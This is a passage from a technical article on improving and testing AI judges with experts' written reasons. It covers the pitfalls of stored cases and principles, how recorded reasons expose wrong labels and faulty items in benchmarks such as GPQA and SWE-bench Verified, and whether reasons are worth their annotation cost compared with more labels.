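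A company with a few hundred stored reasons probably has too few for this kind of training, and human critiques are expensive to collect. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) rewards a judge when its whole critique resembles the human one, but the measure of resemblance was right only 85.71% of the time, which made training unstable and the judges less accurate. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to get more from a small number of critiques by turning them into criteria, which a separate model applies to examples that have only labels. The trained judges improved consistently on seven benchmarks, but the criteria cover only reasons that an expert has already explained.

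### Memorized cases

A judge with stored cases can appear to have learned a rule when it is only copying a stored answer. The sign is high accuracy on stored cases and much lower accuracy on new ones. Evaluators can check for copying by changing a small detail in a stored case so that the verdict should reverse. For example, if the judge still rejects the revenue query after someone has made both repairs, it is probably copying the old verdict.

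A wrong case does more harm when the judge keeps retrieving it. Databricks' *Memory scaling for AI agents* describes agents that cited mistaken notebooks from earlier runs and then reused the results with more confidence. Those agents were doing tasks rather than judging them, but a judge that stored its own verdicts would run the same risk. The store should therefore contain only verdicts that an expert has given or confirmed.

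The search can also miss a useful case. When the judge makes a mistake on a held-out output, the evaluator should look for a stored reason that would have prevented the mistake and check whether the judge received that reason. If it did, the judge misapplied the reason. If it didn't, the search needs fixing, and asking the expert for more reasons would waste her time.

### Contradictory and overgeneral principles

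If the store contains principles from two experts who disagree about converting currencies, the judge's verdict may depend on which principle comes last in the prompt. Evaluators can detect this by shuffling the principles and running the judge again on the same outputs. If a verdict changes, they can send the query and the relevant principles to whoever sets the company's policy.

Overgeneral principles are harder to notice because the judge applies them consistently. Databricks gives "Always prefer certified views over raw tables" as an example of a principle that MemAlign might extract. The expert in the earlier record would accept raw tables if the total were right, so a judge that treated this principle as a requirement would fail some queries that she would pass.

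Such principles can make a judge much less accurate, as the notebook study suggests. On the dimension for logging experiments, the original judge was already close to the experts, with an error of 0.062. When Nosov and colleagues gave it principles without stored cases, the error rose to 0.396. When they included the cases, the judge was not significantly worse than the original. The cases probably showed it how far to apply each principle.

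To find which principle caused a set of incorrect fail verdicts, an evaluator can remove one principle at a time and see which verdicts change. She should then find the expert's original wording and restore any condition the summary left out.

### Reasons unconnected to the verdict

A judge can also give a sensible reason that didn't affect its verdict, and the recovery test from the PRIMEAPE study can't detect this.

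Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated*, tested whether irrelevant information changes what judges say. Five small open models compared pairs of summaries and explained their choices. In most of the tests, a single language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so there was little to choose between them. The researchers kept the texts the same and changed only what the judge saw beside them:

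- No labels.
- Labels that attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older method.
- The same labels, swapped.
- A credible-looking badge that carried no information.
- Swapped labels, followed by a correction.

With an ordinary prompt, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed after the correction, although the summaries had not. When a verdict stayed the same after the labels were swapped, its explanation still tended to change a great deal, though exactly how much is uncertain. The paper reports an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1, but as it defines that scale, two explanations of the same verdict would have to be nearly opposite to score so high. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount.

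The evidence that judges favored a particular label is weaker. All the shifts in verdicts went towards the summary credited to a language model when the labels were in their original places, but almost none did when the labels were swapped. A judge influenced only by that label should have shifted towards it both times, so something else, such as the order of the summaries, may have affected the verdicts.

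The researchers' remedy, *proof before preference*, makes the judge collect evidence before it gives a verdict. The judge first writes notes on accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them. It can't change these notes later and has to base its scores and verdict on them. With this method, only 5% to 22% of verdicts changed after the correction.

In another test, the researchers padded one summary with redundant text. The share of verdicts favoring the padded summary rose by 4 to 11 percentage points with the ordinary prompt and by at most 2 with proof before preference. When the prompt listed the four criteria but did not make the judge commit to its evidence first, the share rose by 9 to 14 points. A list of criteria therefore doesn't protect a judge from irrelevant influences, and in this test it increased the effect of padding.

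Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals, and they tested only summaries. Proof before preference also produced many more ties, with judges calling 82% to 94% of equivalent pairs a tie without labels, compared with almost none under the ordinary prompt. A tie is the right answer for two paraphrases, but a judge that called every pair a tie would also be unaffected by labels. Evaluators should check that the method still detects real differences before adopting it.

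### A test with a labels-only control

To find out whether stored reasons improve a judge, an evaluator can compare five versions of it on the same held-out outputs:

| Version | What it receives |
|---|---|
| Original | The rubric |
| Calibrated | The rubric, with a correction to its scores learned from the training labels |
| Labels only | The rubric and stored cases with their verdicts |
| Labels and reasons | The same, with the expert's reasons |
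| Shuffled reasons | The same, but with each reason moved to a different case with the same verdict |

All five versions should use the same language model, and the last three should retrieve the same cases for each output. If the method also extracts principles, the labels-only version should infer its principles from the verdicts. Otherwise it would lack both reasons and principles, and the comparison would overstate the benefit of the reasons. The shuffled version tests whether the content of the reasons matters or whether any extra text about queries would help as much.

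The evaluator first sets aside the held-out outputs and their near copies. She chooses the main measure, such as F1 on fails, before seeing any results. She then tests the versions with 5, 20 and 50 training cases, since reasons may help only when there are few cases. She should repeat the test at each size with several random selections, because with five cases, the choice of cases could easily matter more than whether they include reasons.

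Suppose that, on 200 held-out queries, the judge with reasons is right on 18 that the labels-only judge gets wrong, and wrong on 8 that the labels-only judge gets right. Its accuracy is then five percentage points higher. But if the two judges were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time, so even 200 queries are too few to firmly establish a five-point gain. Confirming a slight advantage like the one Databricks reported would take a larger test.

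Accuracy alone won't show whether the judge has learned the expert's reasons. For queries that both the expert and the judge marked as failing, someone who doesn't know which version of the judge produced the verdict should compare the two reasons. The evaluator can then repair the fault the judge named and run the judge again on the repaired query, provided the original query isn't in the store. She should also add harmless comments to some of the queries and check that neither the verdict nor the reason changes.

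The judge needs further checks once it is in use. At Netflix, at least three people label each message in a weekly sample, and the majority verdict becomes the standard. Kong and colleagues score the judge and each person against that standard. The judge triggers an alert if its score on any measure falls more than two standard deviations below the people's average. If three people score 90%, 94% and 98%, their average is 94% and the standard deviation is 4 points, so a score below 86% from the judge triggers an alert.

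This allows for weeks when the messages are hard for everyone, but three raters give only a rough estimate of how much people vary. If they happened to score 94%, 94% and 95%, the judge would need to score about 93%. A team with few raters could combine several weeks of scores before calculating the limit. Whenever the guidelines change, a team should also correct any held-out verdicts that the new guidelines would reverse, then rerun the held-out test.

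## How reasons expose wrong labels and faulty test items

Testing a judge on held-out verdicts treats those verdicts as right, but some won't be. An expert can misread a query, an answer key can contain a mistake, and a request can have two sensible answers. In each case, the dataset may show only a "pass" in the key and a "fail" from the expert. A majority vote doesn't establish which is correct, because two experts can make the same mistake while a third is right.

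### Sorting a disagreement

An evaluator who has both reasons can work through three questions in order:

1. *Are both reasons true?* She turns each reason into a claim about the output and checks it. If one is false, she shows the evidence to the person who gave it and asks whether they withdraw the verdict.
2. *Did both people read the task in the same way?* If they didn't, the item is ambiguous. She rewrites the request so that it has one reading, then has both people judge a new output.
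3. *Does a written rule settle the matter?* If so, one of them overlooked or misapplied it. If not, both verdicts are defensible. She keeps both labels or asks whoever sets the policy to choose.

Here is one case of each kind:

| Case | Reason for passing | Reason for failing | What the evaluator finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | "Line 6 removes cancelled orders." | "It counts cancelled orders." | Line 6 looks for the status `canceled`, but the database spells it `cancelled`, so the line removes nothing. |
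| Ambiguous item | "It lists the ten customers who spent the most." | "It should list the ten who order most often." | The user asked for "our top ten customers", which could mean either. |
| Both defensible | "Every total is right." | "Someone typed the segment names into the query, so it will miss any new segment." | Both statements are true, and no rule says whether a query has to keep working next year. |

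The evaluator should check the reasons without knowing which one came from the answer key or the senior expert, since she might check that one less carefully. If the key has no reason, she should ask its writer for one before deciding that the expert was wrong. If the key is wrong, she has to rescore every system that took the test, because some lost points for a right answer.

### VariErr

Slips are hardest to recognize on tasks where several labels are legitimate. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *VariErr NLI*, using 500 natural language inference items on which earlier annotators had disagreed. Four annotators gave each item one or more of the labels "true", "false" and "either", and wrote a sentence to explain each label they chose, producing 1,933 explanations in total. At least a month later, the same four annotators saw all the anonymized explanations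 for each item, including their own, and judged whether each one made sense for its label.

The researchers count a label as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation for it. One text says that a newspaper's price for preprints "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the second sentence says they can cost as much as $5. The annotators gave all three labels:

- One chose "true" and wrote "5 dollars for a piece of newspaper." All four later rejected this, including its writer.
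- Two chose "either" because the text gives only the lowest price. All four accepted this.
- One chose "false" because the text says 5 or 6 cents, not $5. Its writer later rejected this, although two colleagues accepted it.

"True" and "false" therefore both count as errors, but a majority of the colleagues would have kept "false".

By this definition, 129 of the 878 different labels on the items were errors, or about 15%. The remaining labels average 1.5 per item, so many items still had more than one defensible answer. The researchers also report self-identified errors in 188 of the 500 items. Because 129 wrong labels can affect at most 129 items, that figure must include items on which someone withdrew an explanation but another explanation still supported the label.

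Agreement between annotators, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.35 at first. It rose to 0.50 when explanations that their own writers rejected were removed, and to 0.69 when those that most colleagues rejected were removed. Some of the rise to 0.69 is automatic, because removing the explanations that colleagues reject leaves the ones they agree on.

The researchers then tested how well various methods could find the errors. Each method ranked the 878 labels from most to least suspicious:

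| Method | Sees explanations? | Errors in its top 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | No | 15 |
| Best method based on training a classifier | No | 24 |
| How few of the four annotators chose the label | No | 42 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 46 |
| How few colleagues accepted the explanations | Yes | 47 |

Counting votes found nearly as many errors as reading the explanations. The method that scored best on a measure of the whole ranking also used no explanations. It ranked items by vote count and broke ties with the trained classifier. An evaluator short of time could therefore use the labels to choose which items to review, and read the reasons only to work out what went wrong.

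The definition depends on annotators' willingness to change their minds. It misses the mistake of an annotator who holds a wrong view for months, and it counts an error when an annotator gives up a sound view after reading her colleagues' explanations. An evaluator who uses the method should ask why an expert withdrew a verdict.

### Admitted mistakes in GPQA

GPQA, released in 2023, is a set of hard multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. In a post hosted by NYU, one of its makers describes how the team checked the questions. Experts in the same field answered one another's questions, then read the writer's answer and explanation and commented on the question. They chose the writer's answer 65% of the time, so up to 35% of the questions might have been faulty.

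The team then read all the responses. In about a quarter of the disagreements, the validator had admitted or described their own mistake. Discounting these cases, which account for about 9 of the 35 percentage points of disagreement, raises expert accuracy to 74% and lowers the possible share of faulty questions to 26%. The team couldn't have made this correction from the labels alone, because a validator's mistake and a wrong answer key produce the same mismatch.

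The comments also affected which questions entered GPQA Diamond, a 198-question subset that developers often use. According to the post, a question qualified if both validators answered correctly, or if one did and the other made a clear mistake. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) mentions only the first condition, so its readers wouldn't know that some questions were included because of how the team read a comment.

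The team looked for mistakes only where validators disagreed with the keyed answer. But a validator can also choose that answer for a bad reason, and a random guess among four options will match it a quarter of the time. The maker thinks such false agreement is rare but has not measured it. A validator's admission of a mistake isn't conclusive either, since the validator may have given in to a confident explanation.

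The first validator of a question about quantum computing admitted a careless mistake and said they liked the question. The second pointed out that the question's wording treated a property of quantum processes as a property of quantum states. The team revised questions only once, after the first validator, so the wording stayed. The maker also reports a formula error that neither quoted comment mentions.

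In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) used question writers' explanations to check Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions. If an explanation leads to one answer and the answer key gives another, at least one of them is wrong. Experts judged the question, answer and explanation separately, and also saw whether models reached the answer in the key. The team kept 668 questions unchanged and repaired 1,143. It marked the other 689 as uncertain, each with a note on the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it.

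Eight models scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher on questions with faulty wording or wrong answers after those errors were corrected. Part of that gain may come from how the questions were selected, because models' answers had helped to identify the faulty ones.

### SWE-bench Verified

Software benchmarks often use tests as their answer key. In SWE-bench, a model gets a project's code and a report of a problem, and must write a *patch*, a change to the code that solves the problem. The benchmark then runs tests that the project's developers wrote for their own solution. The model has no access to the tests or the discussion that led to them.

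The tests can therefore reject good work. In one task, a user reported that a function ignored its `copy` setting. The developers decided to phase the setting out, and their test passes only if the function shows a warning in their exact wording, which a model could hardly guess.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an attempt to remove such tasks. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks, with three people on each. For each task they recorded:

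- how badly the problem description was underspecified, from 0 to 3, with a written note
- how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, also from 0 to 3 with a note
- how long a developer would need to solve it
- any other major fault, in their own words.

OpenAI dropped a task if any of its three reviewers gave it a 2 or 3 on either scale or reported another major fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for their descriptions and 61.1% for their tests, and OpenAI dropped 68.3% in all. It chose the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the rest.

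This strict filter still missed a lot. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that the model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had material faults:

| Fault | Share of the 138 | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the description never mentions. |
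| Tests check for behavior that the description leaves out | 18.8% | The developers fixed three problems at once, but the description covers only one. |
| Other | 5.1% | – |

These shares add up to 82 tasks, or 16% of the full benchmark. The true share may be higher, since nobody audited the other 362 tasks. Applying the 59.4% to all 500 would be wrong, because OpenAI picked tasks that o3 often failed, and faulty tests are one cause of failure.

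All 82 tasks had passed three reviewers in 2024. The audit doesn't show whether those reviewers overlooked the faults or noticed them and rated them as minor, which would have left the tasks in. OpenAI published the 2024 annotations, so anyone can look up what the reviewers wrote about the `get_annotation` task. If they noticed the import and scored it 1, the scale needs a clearer definition of "severe". If they missed it, showing reviewers some failed solutions might help, but a clearer definition won't.

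### Faults that an audit of failures can't find

The 2026 audit examined only tasks that a model had failed, so it could find tests that were too strict but was unlikely to find tests that were too lenient. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* covers both kinds for SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark that OpenAI had recommended as a replacement. Software flagged 286 of its 731 tasks, and five engineers reviewed each flagged task, forming their own view before they read the automated analysis. They judged 249 tasks to be broken. A separate review, in which AI agents investigated the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, found 200 broken tasks. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and has withdrawn its recommendation.

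The engineers were more likely than the agents to record several faults for one task. A team that repairs only the first recorded fault may therefore release a task that is still broken. The fault the engineers recorded most often was tests that let incomplete solutions pass, which they found in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review.

The choice of items for review also limits what an audit can find. Stanford AI Lab compared statistical methods for flagging invalid questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Each method flagged a different set of questions, and none found all the invalid ones. Reviewing a random sample of unflagged items as well lets evaluators estimate how many faults the methods missed.

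The developers' own solution can be wrong too. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Claude models reviewed patches that the researchers had already labeled correct or wrong. The models rejected patches labeled correct 27 times. These counted as mistakes, but in 18 of them the model had named a real defect that the official solution shares. Only one rejection rested on a defect that doesn't occur. One version of Claude Haiku also accepted 28 wrong patches, even though 16 of its reviews described the defect. Since it had noticed the defect in those cases, a developer trying to improve the reviewer needs to know whether it considered the defect outside the scope of the task.

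### What maintainers rejected

Tests cover only part of what makes a patch acceptable. The research organization METR (2026) asked four *maintainers*, the developers who decide what goes into a project, to review 296 AI-written patches for SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The patches came from five models released in 2024 and 2025. For each one the maintainers recorded:

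- whether they would accept it or request changes
- the main reason for requesting changes: it doesn't solve the problem, it breaks other code, or the code is of poor quality
- written comments
- how far it had progressed towards an acceptable patch, from 0 to 100%
- their confidence, how long the review took and how long they would need to write the patch themselves.

METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted years earlier, without saying which ones they were. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divides each model's acceptance rate by 68%. For example, a model with a 34% acceptance rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. Even with this adjustment, about half of the AI patches that passed the tests were not good enough to accept. The 68% is uncertain, since with 47 patches the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

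The recorded reasons showed differences between models that weren't visible in their acceptance rates. Claude Opus 4's rate was barely higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many more of its patches passed the tests and fell short only on code quality. GPT-5 was weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models. Some patches passed the tests without solving the reported problem, so the tests for those tasks were too lenient.

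The reviews missed some things as well. Some rejections had no documented reason, so METR categorized them as "other". Maintainers also couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, so they may have overlooked faults that appear only when the code runs.

METR found a lower rate of faulty tests than OpenAI's audit did, but both findings could be right. OpenAI found 82 faulty tasks, which are 16% of the benchmark. In METR's study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found only one task whose tests had rejected a valid patch. METR did not choose these patches at random, and 1 in 27 is consistent with a true rate as high as 19%.

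Without a form like METR's, maintainers often leave no reason. *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) tried to sort 306 rejected AI-written fixes using the discussions about them on GitHub, a site where developers share code, but found no clear reason for 151 of the rejections. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) also reports that maintainers dismissed many security fixes without recording why.

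### Re-scoring old verdicts

A verdict can also become wrong when the standard changes. *Re-scoring* means working out what the old verdicts would be under a new criterion. If the evaluator recorded the reasons for each verdict and what would have reversed it, she can find the verdicts that depended on the old criterion.

Suppose an expert judged 200 revenue queries under a guideline that failed any query that read raw tables. She passed 120 and failed 80, a pass rate of 60%. The company now accepts raw tables if the total is right. Her reasons divide the 80 fails like this:

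| Faults on record | Queries | Under the new guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Raw tables only | 30 | May pass |
| Raw tables, and another fault that justifies a fail by itself | 14 | Still fail |
| Other faults only | 36 | Still fail |

The 120 passes remain passes because the guideline has only become more lenient. The expert has to rejudge 30 of the 80 fails, so the new pass rate is between 60% (120 of 200) and 75% (150 of 200). Without the recorded reasons, she would have to rejudge all 80.

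The evaluator shouldn't simply change the 30 fails to passes, because experts record only the faults they notice. Once the expert had seen the raw tables, she had little reason to read further. Suppose she rejudges the 30 and finds that 6 of them also wrongly count cancelled orders. Then 24 become passes, and the new pass rate is 144 of 200, or 72%.

Stored reasons help less when a criterion becomes stricter. If finance decides that revenue must exclude gift cards, the 56 remaining fails stay as they are, but any of the 144 passes could now be wrong. A note such as "It includes gift cards, which I'd accept" identifies a query that now fails. A query without such a note could still include gift cards, since the expert had no reason to look for them. Someone has to check the other passes, perhaps with a program that searches the queries for the relevant table.

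How much an evaluator can re-score also depends on whether the expert recorded every fault or only the main one. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and smaller study, reviewers gave each patch a separate yes-or-no score for each kind of failure, so a later user who doesn't care about one kind can ignore that score and recalculate the result. In the 2026 study, maintainers chose a single main reason, so a patch rejected for not solving the problem may also have had poor code that nobody recorded.

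METR re-scored the 2026 reviews under a looser standard, counting a patch as a pass if it had passed the tests and the maintainer rated its progress at more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. Before adjustment for the human patches, the average gap between the tests and the maintainers fell from 34.9 to 23.8 percentage points. But about 85% of the human patches also met the looser standard, up from 68%, so the adjusted scores hardly changed. METR could do this without new reviews because the maintainers had rated progress separately from their decision to accept or reject.

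## What reasons cost, and when more labels are better value

In the re-scoring example, stored reasons saved the expert from rejudging 50 of the 80 queries she had marked as fails. If a verdict takes her two minutes, she saved 100 minutes. But if each reason took another three minutes to write, explaining the 80 fails took four hours, enough time to judge 120 more queries. Using the reasons for one guideline change doesn't make up for that time, so they need other uses to be worth writing.

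Judging fewer outputs also gives the expert fewer chances to see a rare fault. At these speeds, she can give 30 plain verdicts or 12 explained ones in an hour. If 5% of queries have a fault, she has a 79% chance of seeing it at least once in 30 queries and a 46% chance in 12. She may also tire sooner when she has to explain every verdict, and her last reasons of the day may be as brief as "wrong filter".

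Reasons also take up other people's time. Rereading 500 of them at 30 seconds each, for example after a guideline changes, takes over four hours. Developers have to build or adapt a form for recording them, and evaluators have to check that people can use it. For *ERASER*, a collection of datasets with marked evidence, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested medical professionals on three documents before giving them the real work. Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) collected marked words from crowd workers for *ER-TEST*, rejected some submissions, and reversed many of those rejections after discussing them with the workers by email.

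### How long reasons take

Most of the published times are old, and none of those below comes from professionals judging an AI system's work.

| Source | Annotators and task | Time per item |
|---|---|---|
| DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 | Fluent English speakers mark all the evidence in a film review | 5 min |
| DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 | Crowd workers mark all the evidence in a Wikipedia text | 21 min |
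| DeYoung and colleagues, 2019 | Medical professionals mark all the evidence in an article on a clinical trial | 31 min |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2022 | Crowd workers label a short film review | 2 min 21 s |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2022 | Crowd workers mark the words that support a given label | 1 min 50 s |
| Joshi and colleagues, 2022 | Crowd workers do both | 4 min 23 s |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Education experts label a tutor's utterance and write a reason | 2.8 min |

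Each expert in the tutoring study spent 169 minutes and explained 60 utterances, which gives the last figure, 2.8 minutes per utterance. That includes reading the conversation and choosing the label. The researchers didn't time labeling without reasons, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.8 minutes went on the reason.

The medical professionals cost $13 per document, or about $25 an hour, and many specialists charge far more. Their 31 minutes per document is also a poor guide to how long it takes to record one reason. They had to find every passage that supported the answer, in articles averaging nearly 4,800 tokens (words and pieces of words), while an expert who names only what decided her verdict has much less to do. The professionals marked about 4.5% of an article, compared with 1.4% for the dataset's original marks, which didn't have to be complete.

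The time it takes to add a reason to a label also varies. Highlighting roughly doubled the time for most annotators in the 2007 study by Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko. But DeYoung and colleagues say that reasons add little effort on some tasks, citing work by McDonnell and colleagues (2016, 2017) in which people justified their judgments of whether documents were relevant. The added effort may be small there because someone who has just found a relevant passage only has to copy it.

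In the study by Joshi and colleagues, labeling and giving reasons took 1.87 times as long as labeling alone. That ratio is probably too low. Labeling alone took two minutes and 21 seconds, which is a long time to decide whether a short review is positive, so the workers may have been doing other things as well. If the time for each task includes one idle minute, the true ratio is about 2.5.

### The break-even rule

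Suppose a plain label takes ℓ minutes and a reason adds r minutes. An explained label then costs

c = (ℓ + r) / ℓ = 1 + r/ℓ

times as much as a plain one. If *n* explained labels are as useful as *N* plain ones, the explained labels are cheaper only if N/n is greater than c. In other words, reasons have to cut the number of examples needed by a factor of more than c. With two minutes for a verdict and three for a reason, c is 2.5, so 50 explained queries have to do the work of more than 125 plain ones.

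Under this rule, reasons are more worth recording when judging is slow. In GDPval, each comparison took the experts over an hour. Adding five minutes of writing to an hour of judging raises c to only about 1.08, so recording reasons would save expert time overall if it cut the number of comparisons by a tenth. Writing a reason for a ten-second verdict can easily raise c above 10.

Fixed costs, such as building the form, raise the threshold. If they equal the expert's pay for F minutes, N/n must exceed c + F/(nℓ). At two minutes per verdict, ten hours of preparation adds 3 to the threshold for 100 explained queries and 0.3 for 1,000.

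To find out whether reasons are worth the expert's time, an evaluator has to compare two judges whose cases took the same amount of that time. If a label with reasons takes c times as long as a label alone, the labels-only judge needs c times as many cases. Giving both judges the same cases shows only whether the reasons help.

### Three times the price or four

*Machine Learning from Explanations* (Tao and Shokri, 2025) argues that explanations are the cheaper option for images. Tao and Shokri trained small image classifiers on simple drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones. Each explanation was a square around the part of the head that showed which animal it was. Training alternated between making the classifier's labels more accurate and making the features it extracted from the whole image more like those it extracted from the square alone.

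The researchers put the price of a label at 1.2 cents and an explanation at 3.6 cents, based on Amazon's price list, not on timing annotators. They report that explanations, at three times the cost of labels, cut the number of images needed by at least a factor of three.

But each explained image needs a label too, so it costs 4.8 cents and c is 4. At a threefold cut, the researchers' ratio of 3 makes the two options equal, while the correct ratio makes explanations a third more expensive. Their results show where this matters:

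| Explained images | Plain images with similar accuracy | Cut | Cost with explanations | Cost with labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (75.0%) | 500 (75.4%) | 10 | $2.40 | $6.00 |
| 300 (84.8%) | 1,000 (83.7%) | 3.3 | $14.40 | $12.00 |
| 500 (87.4%) | 1,500 (88.1%) | 3 | $24.00 | $18.00 |

Explanations are good value at 50 images but poor value at 300 or more. If the explanations were the only cost, 300 explained images would come to $10.80 and seem cheaper than 1,000 images without explanations.

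The threshold is still 4 for a team that already has the labels, even though explaining an image costs only three times as much as labeling one. Suppose the team has 500 labeled images and pays $18 to explain them all. The same $18 would buy 1,500 more labels, for a total of 2,000, so the 500 explained images have to match 2,000 that are only labeled.

The two classes of drawing differ in one small feature, so a square around it is probably unusually informative. Tao and Shokri also tested photographs of two bird species that differ mainly in beak size. With 60 training photographs, explanations raised accuracy from 68% to 86%. The researchers didn't train on a larger set of photographs without explanations, so it is unknown how many labels would have done as well.

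### Equal hours of crowd work

Joshi and colleagues compared reasons with labels given equal annotation time. They started with 1,000 labeled film reviews and used their timings to work out how many examples crowd workers could add in periods from ten minutes to 48 hours. They then trained a classifier on each enlarged set and, if the set had marked words, penalized the classifier for relying on other words.

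One test used film reviews from another website and edited versions that reversed their meaning. The right-hand column shows the share of reviews for which the classifier correctly classified both the original and its edited versions.

| Added to the 1,000 labels | Originals right | Originals and edits right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.0% | 71.8% |
| 1,229 more labels (48 hours) | 89.7% | 77.1% |
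| 657 more explained labels (48 hours) | 89.8% | 78.7% |

Explained labels almost exactly broke even with plain ones. They cost 1.87 times as much, and 657 of them did about as well as 1,229 plain labels. The 1.6-point difference in the last column is small compared with the variation between training runs, and there were only three runs for each setting.

The researchers draw a more favorable conclusion from their tests on other kinds of review, where half an hour spent explaining existing labels did about as well on average as 24 hours of adding new ones. That would make 16 explanations as useful as 615 labels. But the results for short periods probably reflect chance more than anything the workers added. On the edited reviews, adding four labels to the original 1,000 appeared to lower the score from 71.8% to 68.2%, and four labels could hardly lower it that much.

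A separate, more believable finding is that when every training example had marked words, the classifier did no better on new reviews from the same source, but its accuracy on much longer film reviews rose from 89.8% to 95.5%. So reasons may be worth more to an evaluator who will use her judge on new kinds of output. If she tests it only on outputs like those it was trained on, she may miss most of the benefit.

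The researchers did nearly as well for free by marking every word in a training review that appeared in ready-made lists of emotional words, instead of using annotators' marks. Accuracy on the longer reviews was 95.8%. The lists did worse than human marks in tests of specific language skills, such as handling names, but an evaluator should still check whether one general rule would replace hundreds of separate reasons.

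### More pathology reports or more reasons

Metzner, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Human Clinical Rationales Improve the Performance and Explainability*, trained classifiers to read pathology reports and identify which of 69 sites in the body a cancer started in. The reasons came from specialists checking an existing automatic system. When they disagreed with its diagnosis, they corrected it and highlighted the text that supported the correction. The researchers added these passages to the training data as if each were a short report, and compared this with adding the same number of new labeled reports. They tested a standard classifier and one designed to pick out phrases. Their F1 score gives every cancer site equal weight.

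| Added to 87,252 reports | Standard: accuracy | Standard: F1 | Phrase-based: accuracy | Phrase-based: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.5% | 0.567 | 90.0% | 0.597 |
| 96,679 reasons | 88.8% | 0.571 | 90.4% | 0.617 |
| 96,679 labeled reports | 90.3% | 0.611 | 90.8% | 0.625 |

Labeling new reports did better than highlighting passages on every measure, and the researchers recommend it if accuracy is the goal. But they compared equal numbers of reports and passages without adjusting for the time each takes. A report averages nearly 600 words and a highlighted passage about 14. A specialist who has just read a report to check its diagnosis can probably highlight a passage in it much faster than she can read and label another report.

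In the table, new reports raised the standard classifier's accuracy six times as much as reasons did. If accuracy rises in proportion to the number of reports or reasons added, highlighting improves it more per hour only if it takes less than a sixth of the time needed to label a report. With the phrase-based classifier, highlighting has to take less than half the time. These ratios are uncertain because the gains from reasons were within the margin of error.

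Small numbers of reasons didn't help either. When the researchers added between 100 and 1,000 reasons for ten common cancer sites, overall performance generally fell.

### Reasons that leave out too much

Some reasons are too incomplete to be worth taking even a few seconds to record. In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied three tasks in which a model judges a statement about a text. In one example, the text says that the film company Legendary made films with Warner Bros. and has belonged to Wanda Group since 2016. The statement is that Legendary is a subsidiary of Warner Bros. The human annotator marked parts of the text as reasons but left out the sentence about Wanda Group, the one that shows the statement is false.

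To measure how common this is, the researchers took a model trained on full texts and showed it only the marked passages. Its accuracy on a set of reading comprehension questions rose from 68% to 74%, so the marks were usually in the right place. It answered the other 26% incorrectly from the marked passages, though it would have answered 27% of those correctly from the full text.

Leaving out relevant words did more harm than including irrelevant ones. The advantage disappeared once the researchers deleted about 40% of the marked words, but adding the same number of unmarked words had a much smaller effect. An expert who is unsure whether a sentence matters should therefore probably mark it.

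Training on the reasons in the usual way gave worse results than labels alone on two of the three tasks. On the reading questions, for example, accuracy fell from 68.1% to 67.0%. Carton and colleagues then tried up to 72 combinations of settings and changes to the method for each task. The best combination for each task beat labels alone by 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points, though picking the best of so many probably exaggerates the gains. Using reasons therefore takes extra work to find a method that helps, while a team that adds labels can retrain the model it has.

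When the researchers discarded inadequate reasons by having the model ignore marks that didn't lead to the right answer, accuracy stayed about the same on one task and fell on the other two, possibly because the model had fewer reasons to learn from. Evaluators may do better to ask for adequate reasons in the first place.

### The first hundred reasons

Even good reasons add less as more are collected. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a model to identify how one party in a sentence feels about another, or whether one helps or harms the other. Annotators marked the words that gave the reason for their judgment, such as "hurt" in "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare". Before training on these marks, the model often focused on the wrong words, such as the name of the affected party, so the researchers trained it to focus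 on the marked words.

On the larger dataset, adding reasons for all of the roughly 2,450 relationships in the training data raised the F-score (F1 on a scale of 0 to 100) by 4.9 points. The first 100 reasons accounted for about 2.5 of those points, so on average each of them raised the score about 25 times as much as each later reason. On the smaller dataset, with about 700 relationships, the ratio was about six to one.

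The researchers also found that a model trained on all the labels and only 50 or 100 reasons did better than one trained on 200 examples that all had reasons. This suggests that a team that already has thousands of labels can get much of the benefit by adding reasons to a small number of them. It doesn't show that the mixture is better value, because the first model had far more labels and would have cost much more to train from scratch.

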